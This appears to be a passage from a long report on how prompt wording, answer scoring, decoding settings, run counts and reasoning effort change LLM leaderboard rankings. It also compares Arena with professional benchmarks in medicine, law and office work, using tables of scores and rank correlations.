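Even with a perfect judge, the order of models can change if the tester rewords the questions or changes how the models generate answers. Some changes move every score by about the same amount. Suppose three models score 82, 80 and 70. If a new prompt lowers every score by 6 points, they score 76, 74 and 64 and stay in the same order. If it lowers the first model's score by 6 points and the other two by 1 point each, they score 76, 79 and 69, and the first two models swap places.

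The average loss is smaller in the second case, at 2.7 points instead of 6, but only that case changes the ranking. The effect of the prompt there depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. A study that reports only the change in average scores can't show whether a ranking is stable.

### Typos, formats and paraphrases

Researchers first documented sensitivity to prompt wording and formatting in older models. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues showed that small changes to capital letters, spaces or separators could greatly affect a model's performance. Mizrahi and colleagues found in the same year that paraphrasing the instructions could change rankings as well as scores. Many people assumed that larger models would not have this problem.

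*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by altering questions from well-known tests in ways that shouldn't change the answers. The table shows how many percentage points six of the models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
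|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and odd spacing lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, so they mostly moved the whole table down together. Stray quotation marks or line breaks lowered GPT-5's score by less than one point and Llama 3.1 8B's by more than 21. Among the six open models in the study, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left the order largely intact, with a Spearman's rho of 0.87 to 0.91 between the old and new rankings. Putting quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt reduced rho to between 0.63 and 0.67, which is about what happens when one of six models moves three places.

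Overall, a single change altered the order of the open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes swaps between neighbours with nearly equal scores, so it makes the ranking look less stable than it is. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary variation between runs. The paraphrase results need some caution too, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier for models to process.

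*MÖVE* (2026) tested 15 models on German public-sector tasks with three prompts. Changing the prompt moved some models by as many as seven places, even though its effect on scores was small. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 from prompt to prompt, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. If the 15 scores were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 0.017 apart, and a change of 0.034 would be enough to pass two of them. Scores in the middle of the table were closer together than that, and most of the large moves happened there. The best models stayed clearly ahead of the worst with all three prompts.

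### How the scoring method exaggerates the effect

Some of this sensitivity comes from the program that marks the answers. On many multiple-choice tests, the program checks which option the model rates as most probable instead of using its written reply. On other tests, it looks for the answer in one exact form, so a correct answer in another form gets no credit. Changing the prompt can make such answers more or less common.

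Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 versions of the prompt on each of six tests. They compared automatic marking with an LLM judge that could see the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Google's Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under automatic marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 prompts. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

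The next table shows the average rho between the rankings that different prompts produced on three of the tests.

| Test | Automatic marking, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of how answers are marked. The ARC-Challenge results support this well. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, better marking helped, but the order of the four open models still changed considerably. The figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models, which probably ranked above the open ones whatever the prompt.

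People who checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of the GPQA questions also found more variation than appears in the scores. The model was right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of the questions. Its average score barely changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. A stable average doesn't help a hospital that asks a question once and gets a wrong answer.

Rigid marking can't explain much of the change in rankings on Arena or EQ-Bench's current boards, because a person or an LLM judge reads the replies. Rewording an LLM judge's prompt can also reorder the models being ranked, as *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found with four models.

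### Prompts that ask for reasoning

A prompt can also determine whether a model works through a problem before it answers. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, compared five prompting methods on HELM, a widely used set of tests. They included MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute a value from a patient's notes. Two of the six models scored as follows:

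| Prompting method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 21.0% | 34.0% |
| Same instruction, new format | 20.6% | 33.4% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 35.3% | 34.2% |
| Reasoning, with selected examples | 34.1% | 34.7% |
| Reasoning, with optimised instructions and examples | 34.7% | 34.3% |

Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so OpenAI's o3 Mini has a clear lead with the first two prompts but not with the others. This is probably because o3 Mini reasons before it answers even when the prompt doesn't ask it to, while Claude ran without a reasoning mode. Scores with the standard prompt therefore partly reflect whether a model reasons unprompted. A hospital that always asks the model to show its reasoning would gain almost nothing by choosing o3 Mini for its 13-point lead.

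When Aali and colleagues gave each model its best prompt, the models' ranking changed on five of the seven tests. Some of those changes are within the margins of error, and choosing the best of five results after seeing them favours lucky scores. But o3 Mini had the best average rank both before and after the prompt change.

Once a prompt asked for reasoning, more elaborate methods added almost nothing, averaging 66.3% against 66.2%. Reasoning protects much less against typos and missing words. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason reduced its average loss only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

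Developers can raise a model's rank if they are allowed to choose its prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this on a leaderboard that lets contributors specify prompts for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare them. Giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults was enough to change its rank. Developers get a similar advantage on Arena by testing several versions of a model and releasing the best.

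### System prompts and EigenBench

A company that uses a model usually adds a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. A law firm's prompt might require plain English and forbid guesses about dates. Such instructions can change a model's behaviour far more than paraphrasing the user's message does.

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, measured how closely models' answers fit a written set of values, such as universal kindness or conservatism. Models answered open-ended questions, mostly from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. Other models then compared the answers in pairs and decided which fitted the values better. The calculation gives more weight to judges that score well themselves:

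trust score of model j = sum over all judges i of (trust score of i × i's trust in j)

One experiment tested five models, each with five system-prompt personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona explained 79% of the variance in trust scores, and the model explained 21%.

The 79% measures how well the answers matched a set of values, as judged by other AI models. It does not measure accuracy or usefulness, and it depends on which personas the researchers picked. A Taoist and a corporate spokesman differ more from each other than two versions of a law firm's instructions would. The models also used the personas when judging, so the personas influenced both the answers and the verdicts.

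The split also doesn't show whether the personas reordered the models. If the empathetic persona had raised all five models' scores by 40 points, and the models differed by only a few points, the persona would explain most of the variance while the order stayed the same. Detecting reordering requires the share of variance that comes from the interaction between persona and model, but the reported shares already add up to 100% without it. Chang and colleagues read the 21% as evidence that models keep consistent dispositions under different prompts, which is reasonable but doesn't settle whether their order changed.

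In another of their experiments, a system prompt did change a model's rank. They scored six entries on a set of "loving" values. Llama 3.1 8B came last, with a rating of 1426, and the same model with those values in its system prompt came first, with 1579. The comparison was uneven because none of the other companies' models received the prompt. Even so, a counselling service that plans to write a detailed system prompt may learn little from a ranking made without one.

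### Temperature and min-p

Decoding settings take effect after the model has read the prompt. For every possible next token, the model produces a number called a logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(logit of i / T) / sum of e^(logit / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature. A low temperature favours the likeliest token more strongly, and a temperature of zero means always choosing it, which is called greedy decoding. If only three tokens are possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

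| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Before the program chooses a token, min-p removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a min-p of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.5, the most likely token has a probability of 0.87, so the threshold is 0.1 × 0.87, or 0.087. The third token's probability of 0.02 is below this, so the program removes it and rescales the other two to 0.88 and 0.12. At a temperature of 1, the threshold is 0.067 and the third token stays.

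The effect of min-p therefore depends on the temperature. With a min-p of 0.1, a token is kept if its logit is within about 2.3 × T of the highest one. The third token's logit is 2 below the highest, so the token is kept at a temperature of 1 but dropped at 0.7, where the limit is 1.6.

The order of the steps matters too. If a program applies min-p before temperature, the third token survives even at a temperature of 0.5, although the program will rarely choose it. Two testers whose programs use different orders could report identical settings and still generate text differently.

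### The settings that EQ-Bench and Arena use

EQ-Bench has changed its decoding settings between versions of the creative writing test. EQ-Bench's code documentation gives the settings for the first two versions.

| Creative writing test | Temperature | Min-p | Prompts | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.7 | Not stated | 19 | 3 or more recommended |
| Version 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 24 | 10 |
| Version 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 32 | 3 |

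If the program applies the temperature first, the third token in the example above would remain available in version 2 but not in version 3. Models in version 3 therefore had a narrower choice of words. Paech changed the prompts and the judge at the same time as the settings, so comparing the versions' rankings can't isolate the effect of temperature.

In version 2, the default min-p applied to two programs for running open models on your own computer. Commercial models that Paech reached through their developers' services may have run without it. If so, the open and commercial models on that board ran with different settings.

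The documented options for EQ-Bench 3 include the number of runs, which defaults to one, but not temperature or min-p. No settings appear to be public for EQ-Bench 4. Arena doesn't appear to publish each model's temperature, min-p or system prompt either. It sometimes shows reasoning effort, as it did for the Claude models in November 2026.

Scores on EQ-Bench's original emotion-prediction test hardly varied between runs when every setting stayed the same. Paech later found that small changes to the temperature, sampling method, prompt format or system message could move scores by more than the real change in performance. Such changes rarely switch a multiple-choice answer from A to B, but they can easily turn a 6 for "offended" into a 7.

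Paech's main remedy was to expand the test from 60 questions to 171. If the errors on different questions are independent, this cuts the noise in the average by about 41%. He also stopped scaling the ratings to a total of 10 and gave less weight to small differences from the answer key. He reports that the second version was much more stable, but it is hard to say which change helped most.

### Whether sampling reorders models

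There is less evidence on decoding settings than on prompts, and most of it suggests that decoding settings have little effect on rankings. *QuantEval* (2026) had models write trading strategies as code at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The share of programs that ran changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, much less than the gap between models. The ranking stayed the same, with Gemini and Claude roughly level and ahead of GPT-5.

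*EVALOOOP* (2025) compared greedy decoding with random sampling on 13 models. It measured how many times a model could translate a program into words and back before the code failed. The averages were 6.38 and 6.37 rounds. This rules out a large shift shared by all the models, but gains by some could have offset losses by others, so the averages alone can't show that the ranking held.

*MI-CXR* (2026) asked models to follow changes across a series of chest X-rays and raised the temperature to 0.7. On two of its task families, the effect varied by model, with no general improvement. Such differences can change a ranking, especially where scores are close.

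Decoding settings may matter less than the prompt. *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026) varied both while one model designed genetic circuits, and found that the prompt template made more difference. Because it tested only one model, it doesn't show whether either would change a ranking. No published study appears to have rerun EQ-Bench's writing or role-play boards at several temperatures, although open-ended writing leaves far more room for random choices than a program that must run.

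Giving every model the same temperature may be unfair because developers recommend different ones. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, followed their recommendations, using 1.0 for Gemini and GPT models and 0.6 for most others. A common temperature shows how models compare under one fixed condition. Recommended settings are closer to how a buyer would use each model, but they also give an advantage to developers who have tuned their recommendations well.

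### The dispute over min-p

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025) introduced the sampling method min-p and reported that it improved both the quality and diversity of text in tests that included creative writing. They argued that other sampling methods do not balance the two well at high temperatures, where text becomes incoherent.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and disagreed. The original analysis of human ratings had left out a third of the scores, all for plain sampling, which removes no tokens. They compared min-p with plain sampling and with top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. Across 12 comparisons of quality and diversity at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, min-p was significantly better in five. After correcting for multiple comparisons,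 it was significantly better in only one, for quality at a temperature of 3.

This is a good reason to reject the claim that min-p "consistently" did better, but it doesn't show that min-p has no benefit. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, so the ratings slightly favour it, although the comparisons aren't independent because the same 53 people gave all the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study with a different implementation, in which min-p did better mainly at high temperatures, where every method scored worse than it could have at lower ones.

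Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine combinations of model family and size on school mathematics problems, using 31 temperatures and four sampling methods. When each method had the same number of settings to try, min-p did about as well as the others. In a rerun with the standard prompt format, min-p had an advantage on two of 12 models. In the original tests with an LLM judge, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling, so it had more chances to score high by luck.

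The dispute over min-p is about which sampling method produces the best text, so it bears only indirectly on rankings. Min-p probably has little effect on average quality at EQ-Bench's current temperature of 0.7, which is well below the range where its supporters see the largest gains. It is unknown whether min-p helps some models more than others.

### Variation between runs

At any temperature above zero, a model's output is partly random, so its score can change when it repeats the test. Suppose two models have true scores of 70 and 71, and each run adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. After one run each, the weaker model is ahead 36% of the time. Averaging three runs each reduces this to 27%, and averaging ten reduces it to 13%.

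By this measure, EQ-Bench's creative writing test became more vulnerable to luck when it went from ten runs to three, though the larger number of prompts partly offsets this. Cost usually limits the number of runs. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine tests, some repeated five times and others not repeated at all. A set of 91 long office tasks is run only once, though it makes up 15% of the index.

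### Reasoning effort and the test setup

Leaderboards often list the same model several times at different levels of reasoning effort, and the effect on scores varies by task. In the EQ-Bench role-play scores on LLM Stats, xAI's Grok 4.1 is only one point higher with reasoning than without. On LLM Stats' creative writing board, the gap is 13 points. These results suggest that extra reasoning adds little to a comforting reply or a short story, at least when an AI judge does the scoring, whereas it raised Claude's score on the medical calculations by 14 points.

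The test setup can matter even more. It includes the program that presents the task, passes on the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

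Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That puts Claude ahead when both models use the standard setup, but Astra has the highest published score, 100%, which it reached in a setup adapted to it. That score is a real achievement and matters to anyone who can use the adapted setup, but ranking Astra above Claude because of it would require a score for Claude in a setup adapted to Claude.

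### Interactions and a range of ranks

Testing one setting at a time can miss the largest effects. When Romanou and colleagues applied two harmless changes in turn to the questions for Qwen 3 8B, some combinations lowered its accuracy by up to 45%, far more than either change did alone. The ranking of decoding methods can also change with the prompt template, as *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) found for models that can fill in several tokens at once.

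A tester can look for such interactions by running every model under every combination of a few realistic settings. In this invented example, the law firm tries a plain prompt and its own instructions, each at two temperatures:

| Settings | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, temperature 0 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| Plain prompt, temperature 0.7 | 81 | 80 | 75 |
| Firm's instructions, temperature 0 | 77 | 81 | 73 |
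| Firm's instructions, temperature 0.7 | 74 | 80 | 75 |
| Range of ranks | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |

Raising the temperature lowers model A's score by one point with the plain prompt and by three with the firm's instructions. A leaderboard that used only the plain prompt would rank A first. But the firm will always use its own instructions, and with those B ranks first at both temperatures.

Each score in such a table should be an average of several runs, or the range of ranks will reflect luck as well as the settings. The tester should also choose the settings before seeing any results and test every model with the same number of them. If each model gets its own best prompt, the tester should pick that prompt on one set of questions and score the model on another, to avoid rewarding a lucky result.

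A range from best to worst can widen but never narrow as the tester adds settings, so it means little unless the tester states how many there were. The share of settings in which a model ranks first is a useful addition because it can rise or fall as settings are added. In the example, A and B each rank first in half of the settings. A simpler step is to list the variants separately, as NC-Bench's *AI-ism word frequency* does by giving GPT-4o Mini one entry at temperature 0 and another at temperature 1.

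## How well the rankings carry over to professional work

A law firm that uses the same prompt and decoding settings for every model it compares still needs to know whether a higher rank on Arena or EQ-Bench means better legal work. This is a question of criterion validity. Some researchers have tested it by having members of a profession vote. Others give models a complete job, such as a report on a set of contracts, and grade the result.

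### Doctors, lawyers and engineers as voters

Scale AI, which sells labelled data to AI developers, runs a ranking called Showdown that takes account of its voters' jobs. The voters also contribute to Scale's other projects. They live in more than 100 countries and vote without pay, in return for free access to the leading models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

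Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, used a language model to sort contributors into 12 professions by the latest job title on their CVs. They then analysed 583,043 ordinary prompts and 108,176 side-by-side comparisons.

Requests varied by profession. Software engineers mostly asked for help solving problems (71% of their prompts), while legal and policy professionals asked for writing and editing (32%) more often than for information (29%). Gu and colleagues classed 50.7% of lawyers' legal prompts and 61.2% of health workers' medical prompts as highly difficult. Health workers were more likely than other users to ask about surgery and severe psychiatric disorders, and less likely to ask about exercise, tiredness and skin complaints.

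Most questions about a professional subject came from people outside that profession. Legal professionals sent only 3.73% of the legal prompts, and health professionals sent 11.02% of the medical ones. Even among requests to draft pleadings, motions and briefs, only about one in six came from lawyers.

This matters for Arena's legal category, which selects prompts by subject. Suppose its voters have the same mix, and lawyers prefer model B 70% of the time while everyone else prefers model A 55% of the time. Model A would win 54% of the votes and lead by about 28 points. A lawyer who chose the higher-ranked model would get the one that lawyers like less.

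Gu and colleagues also found that a voter's profession helps to predict the vote, even after allowing for the topic of the prompt. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect looks small. Modelling the professions' different preferences took 209 extra parameters and improved the standard measure of fit by 392.62 points. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common check on whether extra parameters will help to predict new data, the improvement would have to be at least 418 points, or two per parameter. By that standard, separate preferences for all 12 professions would predict new votes slightly worse than shared ones.

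An average over 12 professions can hide a large difference in one of them. Gu and colleagues separated 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks into those made by software engineers and those made by people in other jobs. All four entries from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family had much higher ratings among the engineers. A shared rise across four related entries is unlikely to be due to chance, so a software company has good reason to look at engineers' votes separately. However, Scale has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it recruits skilled people to judge AI answers.

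### Expert questions and verified experts

Arena's Expert board seems to show a similar effect. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the expert and general ratings of 139 models as of 1 December 2025. xAI's Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts, but Opus led by 105 on expert prompts. Those gaps give Opus a 49% chance of winning a vote against Grok on general prompts and a 65% chance on expert prompts.

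Opus 4.5 was an extreme case, since it gained more than any other model. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost a median of 9. A 15-point gain raises a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%.

LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. That is possible, but Arena selects prompts for the Expert board and doesn't check anyone's qualifications, so someone who copies a hard question from a textbook could count as one of the "expert contributors" mentioned on its help page. Harder questions might separate the models just as well, even with the same voters. The gains for Claude models do agree with Scale's result, which came from people whose jobs were on record.

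Specialised arenas restrict who votes or what they vote on. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compare long answers to questions about recent scientific papers. LMArena has worked with DataTecnica on BiomedArena, an evaluation track for biomedical research.

MedArena, a site where clinicians vote on models, checks the credentials of its American users, who sign in through Doximity, a professional network, or give the number that identifies them as a licensed provider. Clinicians elsewhere also supply credentials, but the site can't verify them. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes on 12 models from 357 users by November 2025. One of the researchers works for Doximity, whose own medical chatbot wasn't included.

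Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinicians rated GPT-4o above o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and put Claude 3.5 Sonnet last. Arena's November 2026 table has these three in almost the reverse order, with o1 168th, the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 204th, and two dated versions of GPT-4o 236th and 251st.

The reversal isn't certain, because MedArena may have used a third version of GPT-4o, the one that ran in ChatGPT, and that version ranks 101st on Arena. Each model also took part in only about 260 comparisons, which gives its rating a margin of error of roughly 40 points.

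The licensed clinicians gave reasons for only 153 votes. About a third of these mentioned depth and detail, while about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Some clinicians caught errors that a layperson would have missed. One noticed that a model had described a balloon-shaped structure in a brain cell where the image showed a flame-shaped tangle typical of Alzheimer's disease. Another found a reference that didn't seem to exist. Restricting the vote to experts therefore improves the judgements, but a vote for an answer still doesn't establish that it is correct.

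### Medical answers marked against a rubric

OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* is based on three kinds of task that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work: advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. For each task, a physician wrote a conversation, and several physicians wrote and agreed on a rubric for the reply. In the original HealthBench, a language model graded replies against the physicians' rubrics, and the professional version appears to work the same way.

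The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores from the launch in spring 2026:

| System | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
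| Physicians | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

Putting GPT-5.4 into a product for clinicians raised its score by 10.9 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital could therefore gain more from choosing the right product than the right model. OpenAI made the test, the product and four of the seven AI entries, so an independent repeat would be useful. OpenAI also chose conversations that its own models found difficult, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

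Arena's table from November 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7 at high effort in 10th place, GPT-5.2 in 108th and GPT-5 in 113th. Yet on HealthBench Professional, little more than one point separates Opus from the two OpenAI models. The reasoning settings may differ between the two tests, and three models are too few for a useful correlation. Still, a hospital that chose GPT-5 over Opus despite its Arena rank would have lost very little performance on these tasks.

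### Legal work on whole case files

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. Each task has an instruction, a client's documents and a piece of work to produce (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*). In one example, the model has to read the contracts of a company that is about to be bought and report which of them restrict a change of ownership or a transfer to someone else.

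Legal experts wrote the criteria, and LLM judges apply them. A task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion, so small differences in quality become large differences in score. If each task had 35 criteria and a model's failures were independent, a model that met 96.3% of criteria would pass 0.963^35, or 27%, of the tasks, and one that met 94.8% would pass 15%. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports similar results. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria and passed 27.1% of tasks, while Gemini 4 Carbon met 94.8% and passed 17.5%.

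The strict rule makes sense for a report that a partner will rely on, since one missed contract could be the one that matters. But it also means that a single criterion no answer can meet fails every model on that task. Harvey later removed 17 such criteria.

In Harvey's first results, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, passing 7.1% of tasks. When Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, divided the practice areas into three equal groups, a different model led each one. They concluded that no single model is best for all legal work. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5.5 led one group although it passed only 2.1% of tasks overall, which is two or three tasks if the private test set already had its present 120. The conclusion also suits Harvey, whose software can combine several models.

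Two evaluation companies now run LAB on Harvey's 120 private tasks. Vals AI averages the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges. It gives no credit for work with a "material" hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. Artificial Analysis added this rule after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affected which work lawyers preferred.

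Nine models appear both on Vals AI's board and among Artificial Analysis' top fifteen entries. The table uses each model's highest setting on Artificial Analysis' board.

| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
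| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.3% | 6.9% | 0.09 |

Meta's two Muse Wonder models have the highest Vals AI scores of these nine but score about half as high on Artificial Analysis' board, probably because they hallucinate more. The OpenAI models hallucinate very little, and their scores drop little or not at all. Hallucinations can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Fable 5.2 hallucinates often and still scores higher under Artificial Analysis' stricter rule. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also use different judges and different programs to run the models.

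Astra for Law 6.2, an OpenAI system with a built-in index for legal research, has Artificial Analysis' highest score, 20.8%. As in medicine, the best result came from a version made for the profession, and neither the medical nor the legal version is in Arena's top fifteen.

### Office work and freelance projects

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. One task is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing the correct position of every microphone and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. In OpenAI's original study, people from each occupation compared the models' files with a professional's without knowing which was which.

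Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on 220 of the tasks. It compares models' files in pairs and calculates ratings, much as EQ-Bench does with stories. The first version used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. The second anchored the scale to human professional work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The tasks are much closer to office work than Arena's prompts, but an LLM judge's biases can affect ratings of spreadsheets as easily as ratings of stories.

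In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a score of 1866. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1830 and Gemini 4 Carbon 1733. If these scores work like Arena's, Fable's files would beat Carbon's about 64% of the time. Arena's voters, however, would choose Carbon's answers over Fable's about 54% of the time.

Reasoning effort accounts for some of this difference. Fable 5.2 scored 77 points lower on GDPval-AA at one setting below its maximum, and Carbon's GDPval-AA entry used "high", the same setting as on Arena.

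The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. The score is the share of projects on which people judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a score of 2.5% for the best AI agent at the time. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

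This test has the firmest standard of the four because it measures whether the AI would have served a client as well. It is also the test on which Arena appears least informative. On 22 November, Opus 5.5 led Fable 5.2 by 5 points on Arena, a tie given the margins of error, but Fable succeeded on about twice as many projects.

### Arena's ratings beside the graded tests

The next table combines Arena's overall text ratings with Vals AI's LAB scores from 19 November 2026 and GDPval-AA ratings from late November. The Arena ratings are from 22 November or the same week, except for the three with an asterisk, which LLM Reference copied from Arena's data of 22 October. A dash means the model isn't on Vals AI's board or in GDPval-AA's top fifteen.

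| Model | Arena | LAB (Vals AI) | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 17.5% | 1733 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 27.1% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 | 19.6% | – |
| Muse Wonder | 1512 | 23.8% | 1770 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 9.2% | 1866 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 | 5.0% | 1830 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 | – | 1767 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1498 | 12.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1491* | – | 1730 |
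| Kimi K3 | 1488 | 12.9% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1482 | 11.7% | 1856 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 1481 | 13.8% | – |
| GLM 5.3 | 1481* | 14.6% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1480* | 6.3% | – |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1476 | 10.4% | – |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1448 | 13.3% | – |

Fourteen of these models have both an Arena rating and a LAB score. Of their 91 pairs, 58 are in the same order on both and 31 in the opposite order. Two are level on Arena and count for neither side. Kendall's tau is therefore (58 − 31) / 91, or 0.30. The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

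| Rankings compared | Models | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Arena and LAB (Vals AI) | 14 | 0.30 |
| Arena and GDPval-AA | 7 | −0.10 |
| LAB (Vals AI) and GDPval-AA | 9 | −0.22 |
| LAB (Vals AI) and LAB (Artificial Analysis) | 9 | 0.47 |

None of these figures differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The models often ran at different reasoning settings, and GDPval-AA's top fifteen contains only strong models, which tends to weaken any correlation. Seven models are too few to show whether Arena predicts performance on office work.

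The last two rows show that disagreement between rankings is not limited to Arena. Two companies graded work on the same legal tasks but agreed only moderately about the order of nine models. LAB and GDPval-AA both test professional work, but models that rank higher on one tend to rank lower on the other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on office tasks but comes 29th of 44 on Vals AI's legal board. No general ranking could match both. A buyer therefore has to check whether a leaderboard predicts performance on the particular kind of work they need, since a model can be excellent at stage plans and spreadsheets but poor at reports on contracts.

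The table leaves out EQ-Bench 4 because no comparison of its ratings with these tests appears to have been published. The first EQ-Bench agreed closely with Arena across models of very different ability, so EQ-Bench 4 may also separate strong models from weak ones. But its judges score emotional conversations, while LAB's criteria concern facts, citations and legal analysis, so there is little reason to expect it to rank the strongest models correctly for legal work. There is a stronger case for using it in counselling, though it has not been tested directly against clinicians' rankings.

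### What a preference vote misses

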